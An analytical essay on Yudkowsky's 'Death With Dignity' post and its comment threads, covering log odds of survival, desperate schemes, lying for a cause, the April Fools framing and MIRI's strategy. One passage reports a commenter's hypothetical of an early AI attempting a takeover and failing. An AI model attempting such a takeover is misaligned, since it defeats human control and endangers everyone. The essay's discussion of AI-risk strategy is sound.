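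Vaniver replied that a unit of measurement doesn't have to be a goal. He measures his wealth in dollars, for example, without valuing each extra dollar equally. The objector had already granted a similar point, that for a single policy choice made today, higher odds always mean a higher chance of survival, so both measures rank policies in the same order. The rankings can differ only when someone averages the measures.

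### The gambler's answer

Yudkowsky replied by comparing survival with a gambler's bankroll. A bet with a 51% chance of doubling all your money and a 49% chance of bankruptcy leaves you with 1.02 times your starting money on average, but if you take it twenty times in a row, your chance of having any money left is about one in 700,000. A gambler who expects many more bets does better to risk a small fraction each time. The Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing bets, sets the stake at 2% of the bankroll for even-money bets at these odds. It maximizes the average logarithm of your wealth, which is why Yudkowsky saw a parallel with log odds.

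Yudkowsky argued that playing for log odds in the short run makes sense if you expect later chances to gain more of them, you don't expect chances to gain a lump of probability outright, and returns will eventually diminish if you get far enough. Returns diminish for survival because its probability can't go above 100%, whereas they diminish for money because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person.

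The parallel is clearest when many people contribute. If a project doubles the odds and nothing else goes well, the chance of survival rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. If nine other projects also double the odds, the tenth raises it from about 34% to about 51%, a gain of nearly 17 points for the same work. Someone who counts only the percentage points a project adds today would therefore undervalue it. The commenter Jalex S may have had this in mind when he praised the framework for putting coordination at its center. The calculation assumes that the projects are independent, because two teams that solve the same problem would double the odds only once.

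The objector wasn't fully satisfied, because a rational person's estimate today should already equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Anyone who expects to keep gaining bits should therefore believe in survival more strongly now. Someone who puts survival at 0.1% can't consistently assign more than a 0.2% chance to evidence someday raising their estimate to 50%. The ten doublings are possible for such a person, but far too unlikely to plan on. The objector did allow that someone might reasonably fail to adjust in advance, because "we will find more opportunities" is abstract and has little concrete support.

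Even so, the objector accepted log odds as a guide for improving a policy step by step, and compared them to the partial scores that help some computer programs improve while their real goal is still out of reach. A program searching for a solution that satisfies a thousand constraints may make changes that reduce the number it violates, although only zero violations counts as success. Engineers who train programs to play games likewise reward them for clearing levels or collecting key items when the real aim is to finish the game.

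Yudkowsky then answered most of the objection by distinguishing long-run from short-run goals. He wrote that people should play for absolute probabilities over the long run but chase dignity in the short run, "at least until you're out of the curve's basement". He added that much of the benefit of deliberately adopting an emotional stance comes from making correct long-run play feel rewarding now. Another commenter found the distinction so clarifying that they wanted it added to the post, which never makes it.

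The post hints at this. Yudkowsky writes that he fought hardest when survival seemed to be around 50%, wore himself out somewhat, and is now trying a little less hard, because effort matters more where the probability curve is steeper. He is reasoning in absolute probabilities. If a bit of dignity were worth the same at any odds, low odds would give him no reason to work less. So he used absolute probability to decide how hard to work himself, and offered dignity as a measure for readers who were struggling to work at all.

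Yudkowsky's reply defends the measure by narrowing its use. Log odds work well for comparing two projects when survival is unlikely and the projects carry similar risks, but not for choosing between a safe plan and a gamble or deciding whether to run an experiment. For those choices, he recommends using the probability of survival.

### Comparison with Bostrom's rule

One commenter asked why Yudkowsky hadn't simply used "maxipok", a rule from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The rule is to maximize the probability of an "OK" outcome, which Bostrom defines as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

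Another commenter read the post as maxipok with some added claims about the situation. These were that success is very unlikely by default, that most plans that seem to offer a small but attractive chance of it come from wishful thinking, and that many partial plans would make a real solution more likely to work if one turned up. The commenter's example of a partial plan was electing a president who reasons carefully, which wouldn't solve alignment but would improve the chances that a letter like Einstein's warning to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb had some effect. On this reading, the two rules have the same goal, and Yudkowsky's unit makes the value of partial plans easier to see.

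The post's definition of dignity mentions only survival, while Bostrom's idea of an existential catastrophe includes more than extinction. Bostrom wouldn't accept an outcome in which humanity survived forever under a dictatorship that permanently ruined its prospects, but a literal reader of the post could count it as success. Yudkowsky probably didn't intend this difference. A commenter defending the post described dignity as another way of talking about the probability that people survive and build a flourishing civilization.

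An anonymous commenter noticed that the rules can also recommend different actions to someone who is unsure how hard alignment is. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that the world is a hard one, where the chance of survival is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is an easier one, where the chance is 50%. You can fund a project that adds two bits in the hard world only, or a project that adds one bit in the easier world only.

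The hard-world project raises your overall chance of survival by about 0.27 percentage points, and the easier-world project raises it by about 1.67, so Bostrom's rule favors the easier-world project by a factor of six. If you average the bits instead, the hard-world project scores 1.8 and the easier-world project scores 0.1, which favors the hard-world project by a factor of eighteen.

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's definition supports Bostrom here. Humanity's log odds of survival are the log odds of the single overall probability, and by that measure the project for the easier world gains about 0.43 bits, against 0.08 for the other. The commenter's contrast appears only when someone calculates log odds separately for each world and then averages them. People may do this quite easily, though, because estimating a project's bits usually starts with imagining one particular world, and a pessimist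 will normally imagine the hard one.

Yudkowsky would reject the 10% figure. He puts the overall chance of survival below 0.1%, so he must assign almost no probability to worlds where the odds of survival are even. A project that helps only in easier worlds therefore looks nearly worthless to him under either rule. Someone with Christiano's estimates would readily fund it.

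## The case against desperate plans

The second question in Yudkowsky's post is about people who, unlike someone who knowingly funds a project that only helps in unlikely, easier worlds, lose sight of the odds. His imaginary reader has a clever scheme for saving the world and has heard arguments that it almost certainly won't work. The reader proposes to act as if it will, because if those arguments are right, everyone dies anyway.

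"Death with Dignity" imagines a reader who argues for ignoring critics of a desperate scheme. If the critics are right, the reader reasons, nothing anyone does matters, so ignoring them seems to do no harm. If they are wrong, the scheme saves everybody. When Yudkowsky objects, the reader appeals to expected utility, the probability-weighted average score in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Extinction scores zero, so the reader concludes that all the value comes from worlds where the scheme is feasible and that only those worlds are worth planning for.

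Yudkowsky thinks humanity might survive in some way that nobody has thought of yet, and a person who puts everything into a desperate scheme gives up that chance. The reasoning for the scheme would work if it were the only way to survive. Otherwise, the question is which of the two tiny chances is bigger.

### What he meant by a miracle

Yudkowsky thinks that if humanity survives, it will probably be because people kept an accurate picture of their awful situation and tried to improve their odds, not because somebody bet on a long shot and won. They would survive because the problem turned out to be easier than they had thought and they were in a position to exploit it. This surprise is the miracle he had mentioned in the November discussion. He can't describe it in advance, because anything he expected would already be part of his model.

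Some commenters described what a miracle might look like. Greg C suggested that an early AI might try to take over and fail because it misjudged people, which would frighten everyone and perhaps give them more time. He also suggested that an AI might discover moral truths that happen to suit humans. Another commenter asked whether a miracle was more likely to be an experimental result or a new genius with a productive idea. The reply was that both were unlikely, though an experimental result was perhaps slightly more likely.

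If there were fifty independent possible miracles, each with a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one came true would be about 4.9%. Somebody who had staked everything on one of them would have a 0.1% chance of being right, while people who had kept their options open could make use of many of them. Yudkowsky therefore has more hope for miracles in general than for any particular one that somebody is counting on.

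The comparison assumes that general preparation helps. It could help if an AI tried to take over and failed, because a trusted research team that already understood the open problems could make good use of the extra time. But no preparation would matter if an AI discovered a morality that happened to suit us.

One commenter asked Yudkowsky where the line was between preparing and scheming. Another interpreted him as saying that people should put most of their effort into ideas that already look likely to work, or that would work in many situations. If they can't find any, they can work on an idea that needs a miracle, as long as it needs only one and that one is unusually likely. On this reading, the mistake is to spend your time thinking about a world whose assumptions you wouldn't bet on, and Yudkowsky has no objection to a long shot if the people working on it know that it is one.

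Vaniver compared the mistake to that of someone who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. They grow more pessimistic over the years, but the stakes seem too high to give up. If they could let go of time travel, they might invent a flying car.

### How assumptions pile up

Yudkowsky also complains that people rarely stop at one assumption. They meet an unpleasant possibility, say that they're doomed if it's true, assume that it isn't, and then do the same with the next one. Three independent assumptions with a one-in-ten chance each would leave them planning for one world in a thousand. Even five independent assumptions that sound reasonable, at 50% each, would leave about 3%. Yudkowsky writes that if there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, you would get to use it exactly once. He thinks people who reason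 this way usually don't notice each time they do it, let alone keep count.

Assumptions aren't always independent. Someone might assume that researchers will learn to read neural networks, catch any system that plans to deceive them, and then be able to correct it. All three could follow largely from one assumption, that neural networks are easier to understand than Yudkowsky believes. The chance that all three are true would then be much higher than the one in a thousand it would be if they were independent. But people would have to write their assumptions down to find this out, and Yudkowsky complains that they don't.

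In *Optimistic assumptions longterm planning and cope*, the organizer of a planning exercise describes how three junior alignment researchers tried to solve a puzzle. Each decided that the puzzle was unsolvable unless some questionable assumption was true, gave that assumption about a 70% chance, and carried out a plan that relied on it. All three plans failed. Each researcher then did the same with a second assumption and a third, again giving each about 70%, and failed both times. If their estimates had been accurate and independent, the chance of all nine assumptions being wrong would have been about 1 in 50,000.

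Three people playing with a puzzle don't tell us much about AI research, and the level may have been one where the obvious guesses are wrong. But the researchers could fail, find out immediately and try again, which Yudkowsky thinks nobody will be able to do with a dangerous AI. They were still 70% confident in their assumption, seemingly because they needed it to be true.

### A worked comparison

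Suppose a scheme has a 40% chance of success if a certain assumption holds, and the assumption has a 5% chance of holding. Humanity also has a 2% chance of surviving in other ways, and steady work would raise that to 3%. You have time for either the scheme or the steady work.

If you take the assumption for granted, you will compare 40% with 3% and think the scheme is about thirteen times better. If you account for the assumption's 5% chance of being true, the scheme's chance falls to 2%. Together with the 2% chance of surviving in other ways, this gives about 3.96% overall, slightly less than 4% because the two can overlap. This is still higher than 3%, and it gains more bits of dignity, about 1.0 compared with 0.6.

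With these numbers, a reader who calculates correctly should still choose the scheme. Neither expected utility nor Yudkowsky's own unit rules it out. He rejects such schemes because of factual claims about them and the people who devise them, and in this example those claims don't have to be extreme to change the answer. If the scheme's chance of success is 20% rather than 40%, the total falls to 2.98%, just below steady work. The total is the same if the assumption has a 2.5% chance of holding instead of 5%, or if the scheme does enough damage to halve the chance of surviving in other ways.

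Yudkowsky expects all of these problems and expects them to be worse. He extends his rocket comparison to computer security, where a single overlooked weakness can ruin the whole design. If a plan has ten parts that all have to work, and each has a 30% chance of failing, the plan has a 2.8% chance of success. He would give roughly even odds to a scheme that looked certain to work, even to him. If you would give a scheme a 40% chance, he thinks its real chance is 0%. He bases these estimates on his experience and gives no track record to support them.

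Yudkowsky's argument about harm is better. "If not, we're all doomed anyway" can be used to reply to any objection, good or bad, so people who rely on it have no way to reject a bad scheme. He concludes that the schemes they keep are usually harmful. These schemes also take money and people away from those working on the problem as it actually looks.

Yudkowsky's pessimism makes his case harder to prove, though. He puts the chance of survival below 0.1%. If it were exactly 0.1%, steady work that raised it by half would add only 0.05 percentage points, while the scheme, taken at face value, would add about forty times as much. Steady work would be the better choice only if the scheme had less than about a 1% chance of success even when its assumption held, so he needs his "0%" to be almost literally true.

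Yudkowsky could answer that alignment and clever schemes are hard for the same reasons, so anyone pessimistic about one should be pessimistic about the other. That is consistent, but a reader who shares his pessimism about the world's prospects but not his low opinion of clever schemes should favor long shots.

The argument is also weak against a scheme that people can test cheaply and safely on today's systems, because they would find out which parts fail before relying on them. It also applies less to a whole field than to one person, since a field of several hundred researchers could assign twenty to a long shot and continue its other work, as long as the long shot did no damage. Yudkowsky might agree, since he is criticizing people who risk everything.

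### Robbing banks for the poor

In the post's fourth question, the reader suggests lying about how much hope there is, to keep people calm and bring in money from supporters. Yudkowsky first tells the reader never to reason with expected utilities again, and explains why with the example of robbing a bank and giving the money to the poor. He also thinks lying would destroy the trust people need to cooperate.

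Some people, Yudkowsky writes, think without prompting of everything else that would happen if they robbed a bank, including the cost of insurance, the chance that the police will catch them, the damage to their reputation, and what society would be like if everyone did the same for causes they thought were good. To them these are all consequences, so a consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their outcomes, has plenty of reasons not to rob banks.

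Others count only the direct result, that some poor people have more money. They may well see the other problems, but they treat them as arguments against consequentialism, which they believe tells people to rob banks even though this would turn out badly. Yudkowsky thinks they should stop calculating and ask themselves informally whether something is good or bad behavior. Otherwise, he thinks, they will end up like film villains, with a grand plan that the audience can see is going to fail.

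The reader protests that effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, already know not to rob banks. Yudkowsky replies that people suited to this kind of reasoning would find the objections in an unfamiliar case too. He has just given the reader such a case, the proposal to lie for the good of the cause, and the reader didn't notice that it has the same structure as the bank robbery.

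This advice is hard to apply to yourself, because people who overlook indirect consequences won't notice that they are missing. Yudkowsky also gives no evidence about how many people are like this. One commenter didn't accept the bank robbery example, saying they couldn't see how to get from consequences to a general rule against robbing banks and that a trusted friend might once have robbed one. Yudkowsky could say that the commenter was proving his point, but Yudkowsky hadn't worked through the consequences either. He had listed some and assumed that they outweighed the benefit.

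Another commenter, jbash, found it suspiciously convenient that indirect consequences tend to support the usual rules. People who feel uncomfortable about breaking a rule can look for bad side effects until they have enough to justify keeping it, then stop looking, which makes them rule-followers who don't admit it. jbash agreed that the rules are useful and that people should be very nervous about consequences they can't foresee. This bias may do little harm to the people Yudkowsky is warning, since he wants them to follow their ordinary moral instincts anyway, but it is a problem for people who think they are calculating consequences and trust the result.

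### Extreme measures in the comments

A commenter called rank-biserial argued that a cornered rat should always fight, and asked about desperate strategies that people had previously rejected as too risky. Yudkowsky asked in reply whether those strategies would do significant damage if they failed. He was much more cheerful about long shots that wouldn't "explode" on failure and destroy the futures that still had some hope.

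The suggestions that followed included widespread propaganda and a coordinated effort to set the computer industry back by years. Yudkowsky asked whether rank-biserial expected to succeed, and whether success would save the world. The commenter replied, using Yudkowsky's own idea, that the aim was to buy time so that researchers would have more chance of getting a miracle. Yudkowsky asked how likely the strategies were to work, and how likely the world was to survive even with three or six more years. When rank-biserial conceded that the odds were low, Yudkowsky described the plan as doing the bad thing and then almost certainly dying anyway. He advised the commenter to step back and avoid damaging the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for a miracle.

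Vaniver made a related point about proposals to get rid of computers altogether. If the world could agree to do that, it could probably agree not to build AGI, which would be much less destructive. The hard part is getting the agreement, and a more drastic goal doesn't make that easier.

Yudkowsky could support a plan that he thought was unlikely to work. When rank-biserial asked about making humans more intelligent, he said he didn't think there would be time, but he was in favor of starting anyway.

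In the same discussion, rank-biserial argued that people should break ethical rules if doing so added even one in 100,000 to humanity's chance of survival. Another commenter replied that most people can't judge such small gains and often mistake a loss for a gain. If humanity has a 2% chance of survival, a one-in-a-thousand risk of halving that chance cancels a gain of one in 100,000. Anyone planning something drastic would struggle to rule out a risk that small.

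### If a drastic act looked likely to work

Yudkowsky argues that even if you would break your principles to save the world, you shouldn't break them for a plan that won't save it. He writes that his own ethics aren't for sale "at the price point of failure". He says this makes him relatively safe to be around when everything looks hopeless, since he won't do anything extreme and unethical unless it would work, and he believes nothing of the kind would.

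Yudkowsky's restraint, as he describes it here, depends on expecting drastic acts to fail, so the worry is what happens if he changes his mind. Someone who shared his ethics but had more faith in their own plan could reach the opposite conclusion. The most dangerous person would be one who despaired of everyone else's work but trusted their own, because they would see little to lose and a lot to gain. One commenter expected people who were terrified of death to become more reckless as the danger got closer, and to risk outcomes even worse than extinction. Yudkowsky's measure of dignity gives no reason to refuse such a gamble, since it counts only survival.

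Yudkowsky anticipates part of this worry. The post's imaginary reader asks what he will do when he is desperate and some harebrained scheme has "Goodharted" past his filters. The term comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people push hard to score well on it. For example, a desperate person might consider a thousand schemes, only one of which would work. If they recognize that one and are fooled by only 5% of the rest, about 51 schemes will look good to them, and each will have roughly a 2% chance of working. The harder they search, the weaker the evidence that a promising scheme would actually work.

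Yudkowsky answers that he knows this would happen to a less careful person, and that he will choose to die with dignity instead. This is a good reason to distrust a scheme found while desperate. It doesn't cover a drastic act with strong evidence behind it, and he doesn't claim that it does. He allows that there might be an argument about breaking your ethics if the world really were going to be saved. He also asks readers not to take any of this as a promise to "play nice", though he mostly expects to, because he doesn't think there will be any other options worth taking.

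People who want to know whether Yudkowsky is safe have to trust both his ethics and his judgment of which plans would work. He admits that this judgment is hard to pass on. When the reader says that some of his self-proclaimed fans don't seem relatively safe to be around, he replies that he failed to teach them whatever it is he knows, and that with hindsight he would have warned them not to try.

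## Whether the post was a joke

Yudkowsky's imaginary reader has one more worry about those fans, and asks whether it is unwise to discuss this openly, since fools may do something desperate if they hear that there is no hope. Yudkowsky answers that he has tried not to panic people and it hasn't worked, and that he has no plans left for a panic to disrupt. He thinks that if anybody survives, it will be partly because people talked about the danger, even at the risk of alarming "the story's antagonists". But he wants to leave them an easy line of retreat, and the post's sixth and last question offers one.

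### How the sixth answer works

The reader notes that the post went up on 1 April and asks whether it is all an April Fools' joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky replies, then corrects himself and calls it a preview of what he might need to say later, if matters really get that desperate. He explains that you wouldn't want to drop such news on people without warning. As a joke, the post would be something Yudkowsky doesn't believe, but as a preview it describes a situation that could arise but hasn't yet.

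The reader says it would be a great relief if the post were a joke. Yudkowsky doesn't confirm that it is, and says only the reader can decide which mental world to live in. He says to decide by figuring out what is true and letting nothing else count, which he calls dignity. He used the word in the same sense when he told people with clever schemes to keep living in the world they think is real.

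The reader would still prefer to be told, and Yudkowsky sarcastically obliges. He says many effective altruists disapprove of believing one person without weighing other people's opinions. He adds that plenty of serious people will say that AGI is thirty years away, that nobody really knows anything about the subject, and that there are all kinds of alignment plans nobody has solidly refuted. He expects people who find this persuasive to be happier, more productive and "less disruptive" if they believe it.

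Finally, the reader asks whether to keep some small probability that Yudkowsky is right. He would rather people not do this only out of a sense of obligation. If they do, he wants them to shut the probability away in a corner of their minds and use it only as a reason to stay out of the way of the gloomy people and their hopeless plans. He says goodbye and tells the reader to have fun.

Readers who get this far can probably tell that Yudkowsky considers the comfortable world the false one. He is mocking the reader for wanting to be told what to think. But a reader who stops at the expression of relief, three lines in, will think he said the post was a joke.

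The retreat also comes oddly late, in the sixth question at the very end of a long post whose opening summary says that survival is unattainable. A newcomer who found the post by searching for AI risk suspected that most people arriving from elsewhere would read only the title or that summary. Their only hint of a joke would be the date, and in London it was already 2 April when Yudkowsky posted.

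### What readers made of it

The sixth answer is the only place where Yudkowsky comments on whether he is serious, and it might itself be a joke. The rest of the post is a joke or a preview if that answer is sincere, and sincere if the answer is a joke. Readers could not tell which from the post alone, so they had to rely on what they already knew about him. Unlike newcomers, those who had read the November discussion knew that he had talked about dying with dignity in earnest, in answer to a serious question and not on April Fools' Day.

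Commenters disagreed about whether the post was a joke. One complimented Yudkowsky on turning a good joke post into an instructive dialogue. Another asked, "completely seriously", how to help now that MIRI had changed its strategy. A third thought he was using April Fools' Day as licence to say true and important things, as a court jester might. A commenter who was less pessimistic than the post thought that Yudkowsky "or his April first identity" was overconfident.

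Others asked directly. One wanted to know whether to take the post as a joke and whether MIRI stood by it, and said that "yes, this is a joke" read like sarcasm. Another said that people had already asked whether this was MIRI's policy, but asked again for a clear answer because a person of authority at MIRI seemed to be announcing that it was. A third asked whether Yudkowsky had given up and what he actually thought the odds of survival were.

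The most telling comment came from a reader who liked much of the post. When someone else praised its candor, this reader hesitated to agree, having taken so long to work out whether it gave Yudkowsky's true thoughts or the thoughts he expected to have in some fairly probable future. The reader had taken the second possibility seriously, which was reasonable because Yudkowsky had stated it in his own voice.

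### Whether the sixth answer was a lie

One commenter decided to count the sixth answer as a lie if Yudkowsky really believed things were this desperate, unless he clarified that he hadn't meant to imply otherwise. The commenter added that it would be the sort of lie Yudkowsky himself argues against in the fourth question.

That comparison is fair. Yudkowsky had refused to lie about hope to keep people calm, because it would destroy trust. Two questions later he offers some readers a comforting falsehood for nearly the same purpose, saying that he expects the people who accept it to be less disruptive. But the lie he refused to tell would have hidden the truth from everyone, while the falsehood he offered came after several thousand words stating what he believed.

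The simplest defence commenters made of Yudkowsky was that a lie has to be intended to deceive. If a man says he is a teapot and everybody knows he isn't, it would be strange to use the same word for this as for lying to a partner about a sexually transmitted disease. The commenter who argued this thought it was especially true on 1 April, an unusually good day for saying things that can only be said through literally false statements.

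The critic asked what exactly everybody was supposed to know in this case. The comments show that many readers didn't know whether Yudkowsky believed survival was so unlikely that people should aim to die with dignity. The critic also argued that the convention stops protecting people once they claim to have stopped joking. If someone tells a tall story on 1 April, then says "April Fools! Here is what's really going on" and tells a second story they also know to be false, the second story is a lie, because the speaker has told the listener that the joke is over. One commenter had seen someone make a true statement, say "April Fools" and then make a false one, and agreed that this was bad form.

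The critic's argument is stronger. "Why, of course!" is ordinary irony, but the sentence about a preview is the kind of second story the critic described. The convention was also unreliable on LessWrong that day, since the site's offer to pay for votes also sounded like a prank but involved real money.

Another defender thought Yudkowsky had openly made it impossible to tell whether he believed what he was saying. To the defender, this seemed "a very honest thing to do" if you want to say something without revealing whether you believe it. The defender had no idea why Yudkowsky would want that, but didn't feel deceived. The critic asked whether it had been clear to more than 90% of readers that the April Fools part wasn't a statement of truth.

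This defence fits the later lines of the answer, where Yudkowsky refuses to tell the reader which world to live in, but not the beginning, where he says yes and then gives an explanation. The refusal is also less admirable than it looks. Telling people to work out what is true is good advice about AI, because they can study the arguments for themselves, but poor advice about Yudkowsky's own beliefs, which they could only guess at. Some readers had come to learn those beliefs. One said they had upvoted the post because it mattered to them to know what Yudkowsky thought the most likely future looked like.

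One commenter, halfway through the post, had planned to ask whether posting it on 1 April had more or less dignity than posting it on 2 April, but ended up defending the date. The commenter thought Yudkowsky wanted to give an excuse to anyone who needed to dismiss him for their mental health, and that the best one available was that he had posted his main change of strategy on 1 April and then confirmed it was a joke.

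The commenter called this a "collusion" rather than a lie, and compared it to helping a friend believe you liked their cooking. The friend would rather have the pleasant belief than the accurate one, whereas a liar usually gains at the listener's expense. The commenter also suggested that collusions are common because people, on reflection, are mostly content to live with them but not with lies.

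This probably describes what Yudkowsky was doing, since he says himself that he is offering a line of retreat. It is weaker as an excuse. A cook is one person, and you can usually guess what they want to hear. Yudkowsky gave the same answer to thousands of readers, some of whom wanted comfort and some of whom wanted the truth. He also stood to benefit, since he hoped the comforted readers would keep out of his colleagues' way. By the commenter's test of whose wishes are being served, his answer falls somewhere between a collusion and a lie.

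The charge is fair, but it applies to only one sentence, about a preview, which was false in a way that an attentive reader could honestly mistake for the truth. It is more doubtful that this does the damage Yudkowsky warns of in the fourth question. Another commenter, objecting to that warning, pointed out that if you mostly tell the truth and people know it, they can still learn from what you say. One half-joking falsehood on 1 April, surrounded by hints, wouldn't make the rest of what Yudkowsky says worthless, though it did make the rest of this post harder to interpret.

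### The charge of deniability

In a longer criticism, someone who had strongly downvoted the post suspected that it was ambiguous so that Yudkowsky or others could later deny having been serious about claims that were extreme and had little support. The critic knew that parts of the post were sincere, because Yudkowsky had been saying similar things in public for months, and guessed that the joke was in the exaggerated tone of other parts.

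The critic listed four people with formal ties to MIRI who had commented without clearing up the ambiguity: Bensinger, the researcher Abram Demski, the board director Anna Salamon and the research associate Vanessa Kosoy. The critic therefore wanted MIRI's leaders, Soares and Bourgon, to clear it up independently of Yudkowsky.

This doesn't convincingly explain Yudkowsky's motives. He had made the central claims under his own name in November, and in June he published the much longer *AGI Ruin* without any suggestion that he might be joking. In the comments on the April post, he answered questions about drastic schemes and the chances of survival as if he were serious. Someone who wanted to be able to back out would have avoided all of this. In the post itself, he also gave a different reason for its ambiguity, which fits what he wrote better.

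But a claim can be deniable even if nobody planned it that way. While the ambiguity lasted, anyone who attacked the forecast risked being told they had missed a joke, and anyone upset by it had to wonder whether they were being silly. Another commenter, who did not guess at motives, thought it unhelpful and rather mean-spirited to blur sarcasm and sincerity in something so bleak and so confident. This is the stronger criticism because it holds whatever Yudkowsky intended, and he knew that many readers treated him as an authority on whether they were going to die.

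### Bensinger's clarification

Rob Bensinger, MIRI's communications lead, replied to the critic with a long comment that both Yudkowsky and Soares had read and endorsed. He said the post accurately and honestly represented how Yudkowsky felt about AI risk. He added that Yudkowsky had found the mindset it recommended relatively motivating and was honestly suggesting it to others who shared his pessimism.

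According to Bensinger, only the title and the answer to the sixth question were jokes. The title was a joke because it sounds comical for an organization to announce "death with dignity" as its new strategy, and because it doesn't make much sense, since neither a belief that doom is likely nor a way of thinking that keeps you motivated is a strategy. The sixth answer was a joke because Yudkowsky "sort-of" pretends in it that the rest of the post is a joke.

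Bensinger denied that the post was a preview of something Yudkowsky might need to say later, or that it was unusually exaggerated. He attributed its non-literal parts, such as the 0% chance of survival, to the colloquial way Yudkowsky always writes. This contradicts the critic's guess that the joke lay in the tone.

Bensinger's comment, which Yudkowsky endorsed, also more or less meets the condition set by the commenter who had called the sixth answer a lie. That commenter wanted Yudkowsky to make clear that he hadn't meant to imply that things were better than the post suggested, and Bensinger's comment said they were as bad as the post described. But Yudkowsky made this clear only through a colleague, in one of more than 500 comments, and left the sixth answer unchanged. Bensinger's account is also oddly hesitant. He introduced it as his own model of the post and said which parts were jokes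 "AFAIK" (as far as I know), although Yudkowsky, who wrote the jokes, had approved the text.

The critic thanked Bensinger and said that if this was his best guess about what the post meant, nobody should be surprised that other people were confused. When Bensinger didn't follow, the critic explained that the post contains jokes about which parts of it are jokes. That description is fair, since even Bensinger, MIRI's communications lead, needed a paragraph to explain which parts Yudkowsky meant, and ordinary readers had been trying to do the same without being able to ask Yudkowsky.

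### The concession in July

The clarification didn't reach everybody. In July 2022 Soares published an essay on alignment research, and a reader named Devin commented under it on the Effective Altruism Forum, objecting to MIRI's habit of talking about dignity. Devin disliked the April post's "weird April Fools but not April Fools framing". He also found aiming for dignity so unlike Yudkowsky's usual advice that he was almost convinced it was the only part of the post that wasn't quite serious. Bensinger had said that Yudkowsky did mean that part.

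The writer of the reply, almost certainly Bensinger, agreed that the post "shouldn't have been framed as an April Fool's thing". The reply quoted the same passage from the November discussion as Bensinger's April clarification, and the writer apologized for the distress caused by MIRI's wording and wondered whether the complaint would change Soares's or Yudkowsky's mind. The writer assumed that Yudkowsky hadn't expected the post to have such a large impact, partly because Yudkowsky had said much the same thing in November.

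The concession is a brief parenthesis and, unlike the April comment, isn't presented as having Yudkowsky's approval. The accompanying explanation is believable but covers only part of the mistake. Yudkowsky may well have underestimated how many people would read the post, but he clearly expected some readers to be frightened, because he wrote the sixth question for them.

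## Whether MIRI had adopted a new strategy

Yudkowsky's title presented "Death With Dignity" as a strategy that MIRI had adopted. Bensinger's April comment counted the title among the jokes, since neither a gloomy outlook nor a motivating mindset is a strategy. A strategy is a decision about where an organization puts its staff and money. Two institutes could both put humanity's chance of survival at 1%, yet one could spend everything on mathematics and the other on lobbying.

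Bensinger then listed what a reader might take the title to mean, and gave a verdict on each reading:

| Reading of the title | Verdict | Bensinger's reason |
|---|---|---|
| The largest share of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by how much say each person has, thinks success is very unlikely and will make decisions accordingly | True | This isn't very different from much of MIRI's past |
| Everyone on the research team puts the chance of success extremely low, say below 5% | False | A survey he had run a year earlier |
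| MIRI will require researchers to think in terms of "death with dignity" | False | MIRI doesn't dictate their estimates or how they motivate themselves |
| MIRI has given up on reducing the risk | False | "Obviously" |
| MIRI is making pessimism part of its identity and won't become more hopeful if things improve | False | "Obviously" |

The reading he accepted is about an outlook and who holds it. He added that researchers didn't need approval from Yudkowsky or Soares to choose their direction, so the leaders' pessimism didn't have to change anyone's work. But leaders still decide whom to hire and which projects to expand.

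The answer was probably less obvious to outsiders than the two verdicts of "obviously" suggest. MIRI had announced sixteen months earlier that its largest program had mostly failed. It later reported that its spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, the lowest of any year from 2019 to 2024. A reader who knew that MIRI was shrinking and saw the post's title could reasonably wonder whether MIRI was winding down. But it wasn't short of money, since gifts in 2020 and 2021 were large enough that it held no fundraiser until 2025.

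### Five answers to a survey

In May 2021 Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organizations. He published the 44 replies in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021). The question he cited in April asked how likely the value of the future was to be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Five respondents who named MIRI as their affiliation answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

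If every other outcome counts as success, those five people put the chance of success at 34%, 30%, 30%, 4% and 2%. Bensinger's verdict holds even with so few replies, because one answer well above 5% is enough to refute a claim about everyone. He also thought views at MIRI hadn't changed much in the year since.

Five answers aren't enough to establish what MIRI's researchers believed on average. Seventeen of the people he contacted worked there, naming an affiliation was optional, and he warned that people's views may have affected whether they replied. It's also unclear from the answers whether the two most pessimistic people had the most say.

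The survey's question also differs a little from the one in the post. Failure in the survey includes a future in which people survive but lose most of what they could have had, but not extinction in a war unrelated to AI. Small differences in interpretation affected the answers. One respondent who answered 96% said the figure might be more like 85% if it left out disasters caused by developers who didn't care what happened.

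MIRI's researchers disagreed with each other a lot, but all five who can be identified were more pessimistic than the typical person in their field. Even the least pessimistic of the five gave a figure more than twice the survey's median of 30%.

### How old the pessimism was

Bensinger argued that the leadership's outlook was mostly not new. In 2014, before Soares ran MIRI, the *Financial Times* reported that he saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Bensinger cited this on the assumption that the paper had paraphrased Soares accurately. There is some reason for that caution, since MIRI's director published several corrections to a story the paper ran about the institute that year and was "pretty sure" he had never said one of the lines it quoted from him.

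After a conference in Puerto Rico, Soares raised his estimate of humanity's chances from 5% to above 10%, because the participants seemed cooperative and some important people seemed to understand the problem. He lowered it when the political situation got worse, and again when he decided that those people understood less than he had thought.

On Yudkowsky's log-odds scale, the change since 2014 looks bigger than Bensinger suggested. A drop in the chance of survival from 5% to 0.1% is less than five percentage points, but it is a drop of 5.7 bits, from about −4.2 to about −10. Nobody published a 2022 figure for Soares in this exchange, and his estimate may have differed from Yudkowsky's. But "very unlikely" can describe both 5% and 0.1%, and a person at 0.1% has much more reason to abandon an existing plan than a person at 5%.

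Bensinger didn't know exactly why Yudkowsky had written the post when he did. He guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares had gradually gone from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier" and had become less sure which concrete actions would help, so they had come to think humanity's best chance was for people to talk more candidly and for more people to think very clearly about the problem. If he was right, the post resulted from MIRI's lack of a strategy, even though its title announced a new one.

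### Told what would fail, but not what to do

The critic who had asked for the clarification also passed on a complaint from other people. Yudkowsky seemed to think that almost every approach to alignment would fail, including those inspired by his own circle, but it was unclear what he wanted everyone else to do. He presumably didn't want them to give up or come and work for MIRI. The critic wrote that some people felt he had "hung [them] out to dry".

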